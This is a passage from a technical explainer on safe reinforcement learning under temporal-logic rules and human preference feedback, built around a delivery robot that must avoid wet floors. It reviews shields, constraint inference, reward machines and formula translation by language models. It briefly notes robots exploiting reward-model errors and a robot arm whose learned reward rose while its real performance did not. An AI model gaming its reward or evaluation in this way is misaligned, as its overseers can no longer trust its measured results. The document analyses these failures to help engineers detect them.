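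The simplest training method adds λ · P(τ satisfies φ) to the expected reward and maximises the sum. As with a hand-written penalty, the right value of λ depends on which routes are available and how often they succeed, and the designer doesn't know either in advance.

The Lagrangian method instead adjusts λ during training, raising it while the policy violates the formula too often and lowering it when the policy is well within the limit. This is particularly useful with a learned reward, because a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh any fixed penalty, but λ keeps rising as long as the robot exploits that error by breaking the rule.

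Shah studies LTL-constrained policy optimisation with an ordinary reward from the environment. In one task, an agent must keep returning to a red, a green and a yellow region forever, never enter a blue one, and collect as much reward as it can. His method, Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), considers all the accepting paths through the formula's automaton and gives credit for progress along whichever path earns the trajectory the most credit. Agents trained with CyclER consistently learned to complete the cycle. An earlier method, which gave no credit until the automaton reached an accepting state, produced agents that ignored the formula and collected only the environment reward.

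These methods guarantee nothing during training, because the robot learns about the water partly by driving into it. After training, the policy meets the constraint only if the algorithm has converged to a solution that does. For tasks without a time limit, no number of samples fixed in advance can ensure a near-optimal policy. If each run has a fixed length, the owner can at least test the finished policy. After 299 independent runs without a violation, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a violation in any one run is below 1 per cent, provided the real warehouse behaves like the test environment.

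### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield is a program that sits between the policy and the robot and blocks actions that could lead to a violation. It can protect the robot from the first step of training. It needs a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. For the rule "never on wet floor", an engineer can construct one as follows:

1. The program starts with all the states of the product process in which the robot has not yet broken the rule.
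2. It deletes each state in which every action could lead out of the set.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing changes. The shield then allows only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the remaining set.

Suppose a dry but slippery ramp leads down to the water, and any move on it may slide the robot into the water. The program deletes the ramp, so the shield blocks the move onto it. If the shield blocked only moves directly into the water, it would act too late, because a robot on the ramp has no safe action left.

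If the list of transitions is complete and the robot starts in the remaining set, the shield keeps it from breaking the rule during and after training, however bad the policy or the reward model is. But the policy itself may never learn to avoid water, because the judge never sees a run that enters it. If someone switches off the shield after training, the robot may drive into the water.

A shield also can't enforce every rule. A parked robot doesn't violate "eventually deliver" at any particular step, so there is no step at which the shield would intervene. If the rule included a deadline, the shield could block moves that make on-time delivery impossible. But if the wheels can slip at every step, the robot might never move, so no action can guarantee that it arrives on time.

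The same focus on the worst case can make a shield too cautious. If every action near the dock has a one-in-a-billion chance of a slide, the shield keeps the robot away from the dock. An engineer can instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold, but this requires knowing the probabilities, and small risks add up. At a risk of 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 63 per cent.

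### When the constraint itself comes from comparisons

Shields and LTL constraints both require somebody to write the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) addresses tasks in which the reward is known but nobody can write down what counts as unsafe. A judge says which of two trajectories is safer and labels each one safe or unsafe. The program fits a cost function to these answers and trains a policy to maximise the reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit.

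The comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model with the sign reversed, so the trajectory with the lower cost Ĉ is more likely to be preferred. The safety labels fix the cost limit at zero, and a trajectory is labeled safe with probability σ(−Ĉ).

Li and colleagues found that this standard model underestimates rare, severe costs. Suppose the limit is an average of 5 wet cells per run. In nine of ten runs, the robot crosses 2 wet cells. In the tenth, water gets into its wheels and it slips repeatedly, crossing 50. The average is 6.8, so the policy is unsafe. A learned cost of −1 for each ordinary run and 3 for the tenth ranks all the runs correctly and matches all the labels. But the average learned cost is −0.6, below the limit of zero, so the algorithm accepts the policy.

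Their remedy is a dead zone of width δ above the limit. For unsafe trajectories, the loss uses σ(Ĉ − δ) instead of σ(Ĉ), which pushes their costs further up. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail. They also add a term that rewards differences between costs, which gives the policy a clearer signal.

The method was tested in Safety Gymnasium. The table shows the average true cost of the trained policies over five training runs per task. The third column gives results for an algorithm with access to the true costs.

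| Task | Limit | True costs known | Standard Bradley–Terry | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |

The standard model exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks, by as much as 35 per cent. With the dead zone, the average stayed below the limit in all six, but rewards were somewhat lower. In the navigation tasks (the first three rows), the distribution of learned costs was also much closer to that of the true costs.

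The dead zone has to be about the right width. A width of 2 made the robot too cautious, and a width of 0.1 had little effect. In the example with the wet wheels, the cost of the disastrous run would have to rise from 3 to more than 9 before the average crossed the limit. The judge's answers don't show how much the cost should rise, because they would be the same if the run had crossed 10 wet cells instead of 50. With 10 wet cells, the average would be 2.8 and the policy acceptable.

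Li and colleagues adjust the width during training by comparing the predicted share of unsafe trajectories with the share the judge labels unsafe. In the example, both shares are already 10 per cent, so the width would not change. The method seems to work because a width of about 1 suits the tasks tested, and somebody would have to check whether it suits a new task.

Collecting labels during policy training also mattered. When the cost function was learned only from data collected before training, average costs on Goal and Push rose to 22.70 and 37.48, above the limits. Li and colleagues assume that the judge makes no mistakes and leave noisy answers to future work.

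The guarantee is weaker than a shield's. The policy may break the constraint during training. Afterwards, under the assumptions of the convergence theorem, the policy is a local optimum that keeps the expected learned cost within the limit. Even if the learned cost is accurate, a limit on an average permits individual violations. An average of 0.1 wet cells per run can mean one wet cell in every tenth run, and each of those runs violates the formula "never on wet floor".

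### Learning from old runs with safety labels

If trial and error is too dangerous, a program can learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses pairs of trajectory segments. For each pair, a judge has picked the segment that does the task better and labelled each segment safe or unsafe. For example, a segment in which the robot cuts across the water to the dock might be picked as better at the task but labelled unsafe.

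Their algorithm, PreSa, trains the policy directly, without a reward model or a cost model, as DPO does for language models. It uses a version for robots called contrastive preference learning. It assumes that people judge each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. For the best policy π*, the advantage is

A(s, a) = α ln [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

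where π_ref is a reference policy trained to imitate the data and α sets how strongly it restrains the new one. The advantage already subtracts the value of the state, so no term like DPO's Z(x) remains, and the two segments can start in different places. The program adds up the discounted advantages in each segment and puts the sums into the Bradley–Terry formula.

For safety, PreSa computes a similar score for each segment, which is high if the new policy is more likely than the reference policy to take the recorded actions. Safe segments should score above the average and unsafe ones below it. A logistic function turns the difference between a segment's score and the average into the probability that the policy "classifies" the segment correctly. PreSa then fits the preferences under the constraint that the average of these probabilities is at least δ, using a Lagrange multiplier to balance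 the fit against the constraint.

The constraint applies to an average over the data, so it can be met even when individual segments fail. If 99 segments have a probability of 0.96 and one segment, such as one in which the robot drives into the water, has a probability of 0, the average is 0.9504, which still meets a requirement of 0.95.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the average on the data is close to its expected value if the dataset is large, and conclude that a policy that is safe on the data will very probably remain safe when deployed. This does not follow from the proof, because the expected value is for new segments from the same source as the data, whereas the deployed robot produces its own segments and may reach states that the data don't cover.

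The experiments used the DSRL benchmark, which contains recorded runs of simulated robots and vehicles. A program generated 10,000 comparisons and the safety labels from the true rewards and costs. PreSa's policies stayed within the cost limit in 14 of 17 representative tasks. An adaptation of Safe RLHF, which first learns separate reward and cost models, exceeded the limit in 12 but usually achieved higher reward. The threshold δ controls this trade-off between safety and reward. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 times the limit to 0.72 times, while the normalised reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

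Gong and colleagues also collected answers from people for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. Human evaluators, who did not know which method had produced each drive, rated 85 per cent of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 63 per cent for the Safe RLHF adaptation. They rated 77 per cent as safe for a policy learned from general preferences, where people weighed task performance and safety together in a single answer. The samples were small, with ten drives per method across three training runs, but the result suggests that asking people about safety separately helps.

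## When the propositions, the formula or the answers are wrong

A shield or a fixed formula keeps the robot dry only if the labels are right. In most of the experiments so far, a program read the labels directly from a simulator. A real robot has to rely on a camera or a moisture sensor, and the automaton processes any wrong labels from that detector as if they were correct. The formula and the judge's answers can also be wrong.

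### A false alarm rate of 2 per cent

The automaton rejects a run if the detector reports a wet floor even once. Suppose the detector does this on 2 per cent of dry steps, independently each time. A run of 20 dry steps then has a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33 of being rejected because of a false alarm.

Suppose a program compares runs by their progress through the automaton and ranks every "violated" run last. It compares two dry 20-step runs, one that delivers the package and one that only picks it up. With probability 0.67, the delivery run has no false alarm and the program ranks it higher. With probability 0.22, only the delivery run has a false alarm, so the program ranks the failed run higher. Otherwise both runs have one and the program reports a tie.

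Longer runs are more likely to contain false alarms, so more data will not average out these errors. A dry delivery has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if it takes 10 steps and a 45 per cent chance if it takes 30. The program should rank the two deliveries equally, but it ranks the short one higher in 37 per cent of comparisons and the long one higher in 10 per cent. A reward model fitted to these answers will penalise long routes, although the formula contains nothing about speed.

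Detector errors are often not independent either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, point out that a detector tends to repeat its mistakes. If a shiny dry tile looks wet once, it will look wet on every visit. If 2 of the 100 cells are like this, the false alarm rate across the floor is still 2 per cent, but the errors make every route through those two cells fail and don't affect other routes. The robot learns to drive around the two cells, which does little harm unless one of them is in the only doorway to the dock, in which case the automaton rejects every delivery.

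### Tracking the automaton's state with doubtful labels

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. They compare three ways of tracking the automaton's state:

- The program accepts the most likely label. The robot often dug in a nearby cell that it believed to hold gold with probability 0.6, then drove straight to the depot. The cell held pyrite.
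- The program keeps a probability for each automaton state and treats every label as new evidence. In a cell with a 0.3 probability of gold, the probability of having found some rises to 0.51 after a second dig and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The robot therefore kept digging in the same cell, although a second dig there adds no information.
- The program estimates the automaton's state from the whole history, which allows for repeated errors. The robot dug in several different cells.

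The first two methods also failed in more worrying ways. In a driving task, the camera faced forwards, so the agent couldn't see the traffic light when reversing. The agent that accepted the most likely label often reversed through red lights. In a cleaning task, the agent that treated labels as independent often stayed in the hallway while its estimated probability that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

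In all four test environments, the third method did nearly as well as an agent that had the true labels. In three of them, it used a neural network trained on 2,000 episodes with the correct automaton states, and a new formula would need a new network. The agents also received the true reward during training, which a method like RLAF lacks.

### Learning an automaton from noisy labels

Noise is particularly harmful when the program also has to learn the automaton. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not a coffee machine is present. Only 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so when the sensor reports one, the probability that it is there is only 0.65.

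Earlier methods for learning reward machines fit every example exactly, so a single false alarm can add a transition for an event that never happened. Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, draws several possible label sequences from the probabilities and gives each a penalty. A solver then searches for the machine with the smallest total of its size plus the penalties of the sequences it gets wrong. The solver can therefore ignore a doubtful sequence if explaining it would make the machine more complicated.

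However, a rare but genuine event can look like a sensor error. If the robot drove into the water only once, the best-scoring machine may leave water out. Prob-IRM reduces this risk by generating extra examples from the machine it has learned so far, but these can't help with an event the machine has never included. The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Under these conditions, it performed about as well as methods with hand-written reward machines and better than a recurrent neural network.

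### Learning what the propositions mean

If the automaton is known, a program can learn the labels from the rewards. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) use a neural network to estimate the probability of each symbol from each observation. The automaton converts these probabilities into a predicted reward, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the actual rewards. Rewarding only task completion gave the network too little information, so they used rewards that rise as the automaton gets closer to its goal. In Minecraft-like grids, their agents performed nearly as well as agents given the true labels, even when their agents saw only images.

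The network can also predict every reward correctly while using the wrong labels. If a robot has to visit shelf A and shelf B in either order, swapping the two names changes no reward. Umili and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. With five symbols, there are 3,125 ways to assign the names. On average, about 27 of these fitted the tasks that only required visits, and 6 fitted those that also forbade something. The swap matters only if someone reuses the labels in a formula that treats A and B differently, such as "A before B".

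In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the labels and the automaton together. Their agents generally outperformed agents with recurrent networks, especially on tasks with something to avoid, and allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5 made little difference. The researchers supplied the correct number of symbols, which an engineer usually wouldn't know. They describe the learned automaton as more explainable than a recurrent network, but its symbols have no names. With five symbols, 120 numberings produce the same rewards, so someone has to work out what each symbol stands for before checking the automaton.

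When there is no true reward, a person can label some recorded runs instead. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, train a classifier for each proposition on these labelled runs. The agent can then run any reward machine on the classifiers' output and learn from the resulting rewards. They also add shaping rewards based on the estimated progress towards each proposition. For comparison, they train a network on the same data to predict the test tasks' rewards directly. The table shows returns under the true labels, which the agents never received. The first four tasks are in a gridworld and the last two use a robot arm.

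| Task | Best run in the data | Rewards predicted directly | Propositions learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three objects in order | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Repeat that sequence | 3 | 0 | 5.36 |
| Visit six objects under ordering rules | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Visit three colours, avoid triangles | 1 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
| Lift and hold the red box | 736 | 0 | 1,538 |
| Find and lift the green box | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |

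The robot arm trained on directly predicted rewards had a high return according to its own reward model but almost no actual return, so an engineer who looked only at the training curve would have thought it had succeeded.

### How a labelling error shows

False alarms are easy to find if someone watches the rejected runs. Suppose the robot enters the water in 5 per cent of its 20-step runs and the detector never misses it. With the false alarms, the automaton rejects 37 per cent of all runs, and the robot actually enters the water in only about one in seven of those. A person who watches ten rejected runs will probably notice that most of them were rejected by mistake.

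Water that the detector misses is harder to find, because the runs that cross it are accepted. If one accepted run in 50 crosses undetected water, a random sample of ten accepted runs will include such a run only 18 per cent of the time. Comparisons can help if the judge sees the floor itself and not the labels. A judge who repeatedly prefers one accepted run to another may have noticed water that the detector missed, or may simply prefer shorter routes, so the engineer still has to ask the judge whether there was water on the floor.

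### Whether people can check a formula

It can be hard for people to tell whether a formal specification is correct, even though such specifications are supposed to be easier to inspect than a neural network. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, to judge whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. Their average accuracy was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They tended to approve specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

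*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how researchers and learners understand LTL, in four rounds over two years. Translating from English into LTL caused the most errors. That translation matters most to a warehouse owner writing a rule, and a colleague reviewing an incorrect formula may well approve it.

### Translation by language models

A language model can write the formula from an English sentence. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to translate English into STL. They score each candidate formula on four criteria, including whether it contains the right propositions and whether it resembles a reference formula. For each criterion, they fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to pairs of better and worse candidates. They then train the translator on the combined rewards. The table shows formula accuracy in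 per cent on two datasets.

| Translator | STL-DivEn | DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.3 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek | 47.9 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised training only | 49.6 | 28.5 |
| KGST (best earlier method) | 55.9 | 45.4 |
| RESTL | 68.4 | 59.9 |

The GPT-4 version dates from January 2024, so the table is little evidence of what current general-purpose models can do. The measure compares tokens with a reference formula and penalises correct formulas written in another way, so a manual count is easier to interpret. In 100 of RESTL's formulas, Fang and colleagues found 6 errors in propositions, 15 in operators, 18 in numbers and 14 redundant parts. At least 47 of the formulas were therefore free of these errors, but an owner would have to correct the rest before using them.

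Some errors are hard to spot. In one example, a signal had to remain below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units after a trigger, but the supervised model wrote "eventually" instead of "always". If the delivery robot had to drive slowly for the same period after meeting a worker, the same mistake would let it slow down for an instant and then speed up again.

### Formulas that are correct but too coarse

A formula can also express exactly what the owner wants and still be a poor guide for training. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which modifies such specifications automatically. It builds on algorithms such as DiRL, which train a policy for each edge in a graph of subtasks. If a policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec records some of its runs and tries four changes in turn:

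1. It shrinks the target to the area that successful runs reached and adds the places where runs became unsafe to the forbidden area. If part of the dock is behind a barrier, the robot stops trying to reach that part.
2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, which splits a long subtask into two short ones.
3. It separates the starting points that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the first group.
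4. It adds a detour through another region that is already in the graph.

AutoSpec keeps the first change that raises the success rate above a threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the modified specification also satisfies the original.

On randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, the success rate rose from about 20 per cent with DiRL alone to about 60 per cent with AutoSpec, while average training time rose from about 240 seconds to 390. In smaller tests of single changes, shrinking a target that contained a trap raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent, adding a waypoint raised it from 20 to 90 per cent, and separating the starting points raised it from 40 to 80 per cent. Separating the starting points is useful if an earlier policy can steer the robot to a good one. If the robot begins its run at a bad one, leaving that point out raises the measured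 success rate without helping the robot.

AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. Another base algorithm, LSTS, spread its training across all the edges, and several edges had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not modify them. Under the theorem, an impossible specification would also count as a valid refinement, since no run satisfies it, so AutoSpec has to test each change by training a policy. If an engineer has written "dock, then package" by mistake, every refinement will preserve the mistake.

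### How comparisons expose a wrong formula

A formula that is too coarse results in a low success rate, but the rate can be 100 per cent when the formula is wrong. Someone therefore has to look at the runs, and comparing them is a natural way to do this.

Preference answers are most useful for detecting a wrong formula when the formula is too strict. Suppose a mistranslated formula forbids the robot from stopping near staff, although the owner wants it to stop and let them pass. The judge will prefer runs that the automaton rejects. An engineer can test for this with 20 pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected run. If the formula is right and the judge makes a mistake one time in ten, about two answers will contradict the formula, and the probability of seven or more contradictions is only 0.2 per cent. In weighted STL, an engineer can also detect such answers because, by the soundness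 theorem, no positive weights can fit them.

If the formula is too weak, no such contradiction appears. The robot that slows down for an instant and the one that stays slow both satisfy the faulty formula, so a strong preference for the second looks like a matter of taste. The program may learn this preference, which would hide the fault for a while. But the formula still doesn't guarantee that the robot stays slow, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the preference. An engineer should therefore look for near-unanimous preferences between runs that satisfy the formula, since they may point to a missing rule.

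### When the judge's answers conflict

People change their minds, misclick and lose concentration. Exact automaton learning is most vulnerable to the resulting errors. REMAP assumes a consistent teacher, and its sorting procedure avoids questions whose answers already follow from earlier ones. Errors are therefore hard to detect, because a wrong answer can put a sequence in the wrong place without contradicting any other answer. Repeating questions helps if the errors are independent. With an error rate of 1 per cent, asking each of 780 questions three times and taking the majority gives a 79 per cent chance that all the results are correct. However, this takes 2,340 answers, and a tired judge may make more errors.

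A statistical reward model can be fitted even to contradictory answers, so it can hide the contradiction. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward, as if the judge had no preference, although every answer was definite. The only sign of a problem is the loss, which stays at 0.69 per comparison.

Random errors also distort the sizes of the differences. Suppose an attentive judge would prefer delivery to "package only" 95 per cent of the time, and "package only" to a violation 99 per cent of the time. If a violation is worth 0 and delivery is worth 1, the model gives "package only" a value of 0.61. If the judge accidentally gives the opposite answer one time in ten, the two rates fall to 86 and 89 per cent and the value drops to 0.54. A robot trained on these answers would give up a guaranteed "package only" for a 57 per cent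 chance of delivery and a 43 per cent chance of a violation, while one trained on the attentive judge's answers would not.

The program can correct for this if it has the error rate. Christiano and colleagues make such a correction by assuming that people answer at random one time in ten, but a fixed rate does not suit a judge who gets tired. In their training loop, later questions also tend to concern a more skilled robot, so errors from tiredness would affect the finest distinctions. Estimating a separate error rate for each part of a session would be better.

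Shah's program instead drops some of the answers when they contradict each other. Penalties like Prob-IRM's could offer a compromise, letting the solver ignore any answer but with a small penalty for a doubtful one and a large penalty for a reliable one. Parac and colleagues apply their penalties to labels, and none of the work described so far has tried applying them to comparisons.

### Checking the judge against the formula

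The program can use a formula to check whether a judge is still paying attention, by occasionally showing a dry delivery next to a run through the water. A judge who gets 19 of 20 such pairs right in the first half hour and 13 in the second probably needs a break. These pairs are easy, so they measure attention better than accuracy on close calls. For close calls, the program can repeat a question later. If someone has a clear preference but answers wrongly one time in ten, the two answers will differ 18 per cent of the time. A higher rate could mean that the judge makes more errors or that the two runs are about equally good.

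These checks assume that the formula and the labels are right. When a judge prefers a run that the automaton has rejected, the engineer can first check whether the floor was wet at the step where the automaton moved to "violated". If it was dry, the detector was wrong. If it was wet, the engineer can show the judge the same pair again on another day. A judge who still prefers the wet run probably disagrees with the rule, and the owner must decide whether to keep it. The engineer investigates only when the judge and the automaton disagree, so water that both the detector and the judge miss goes unnoticed.
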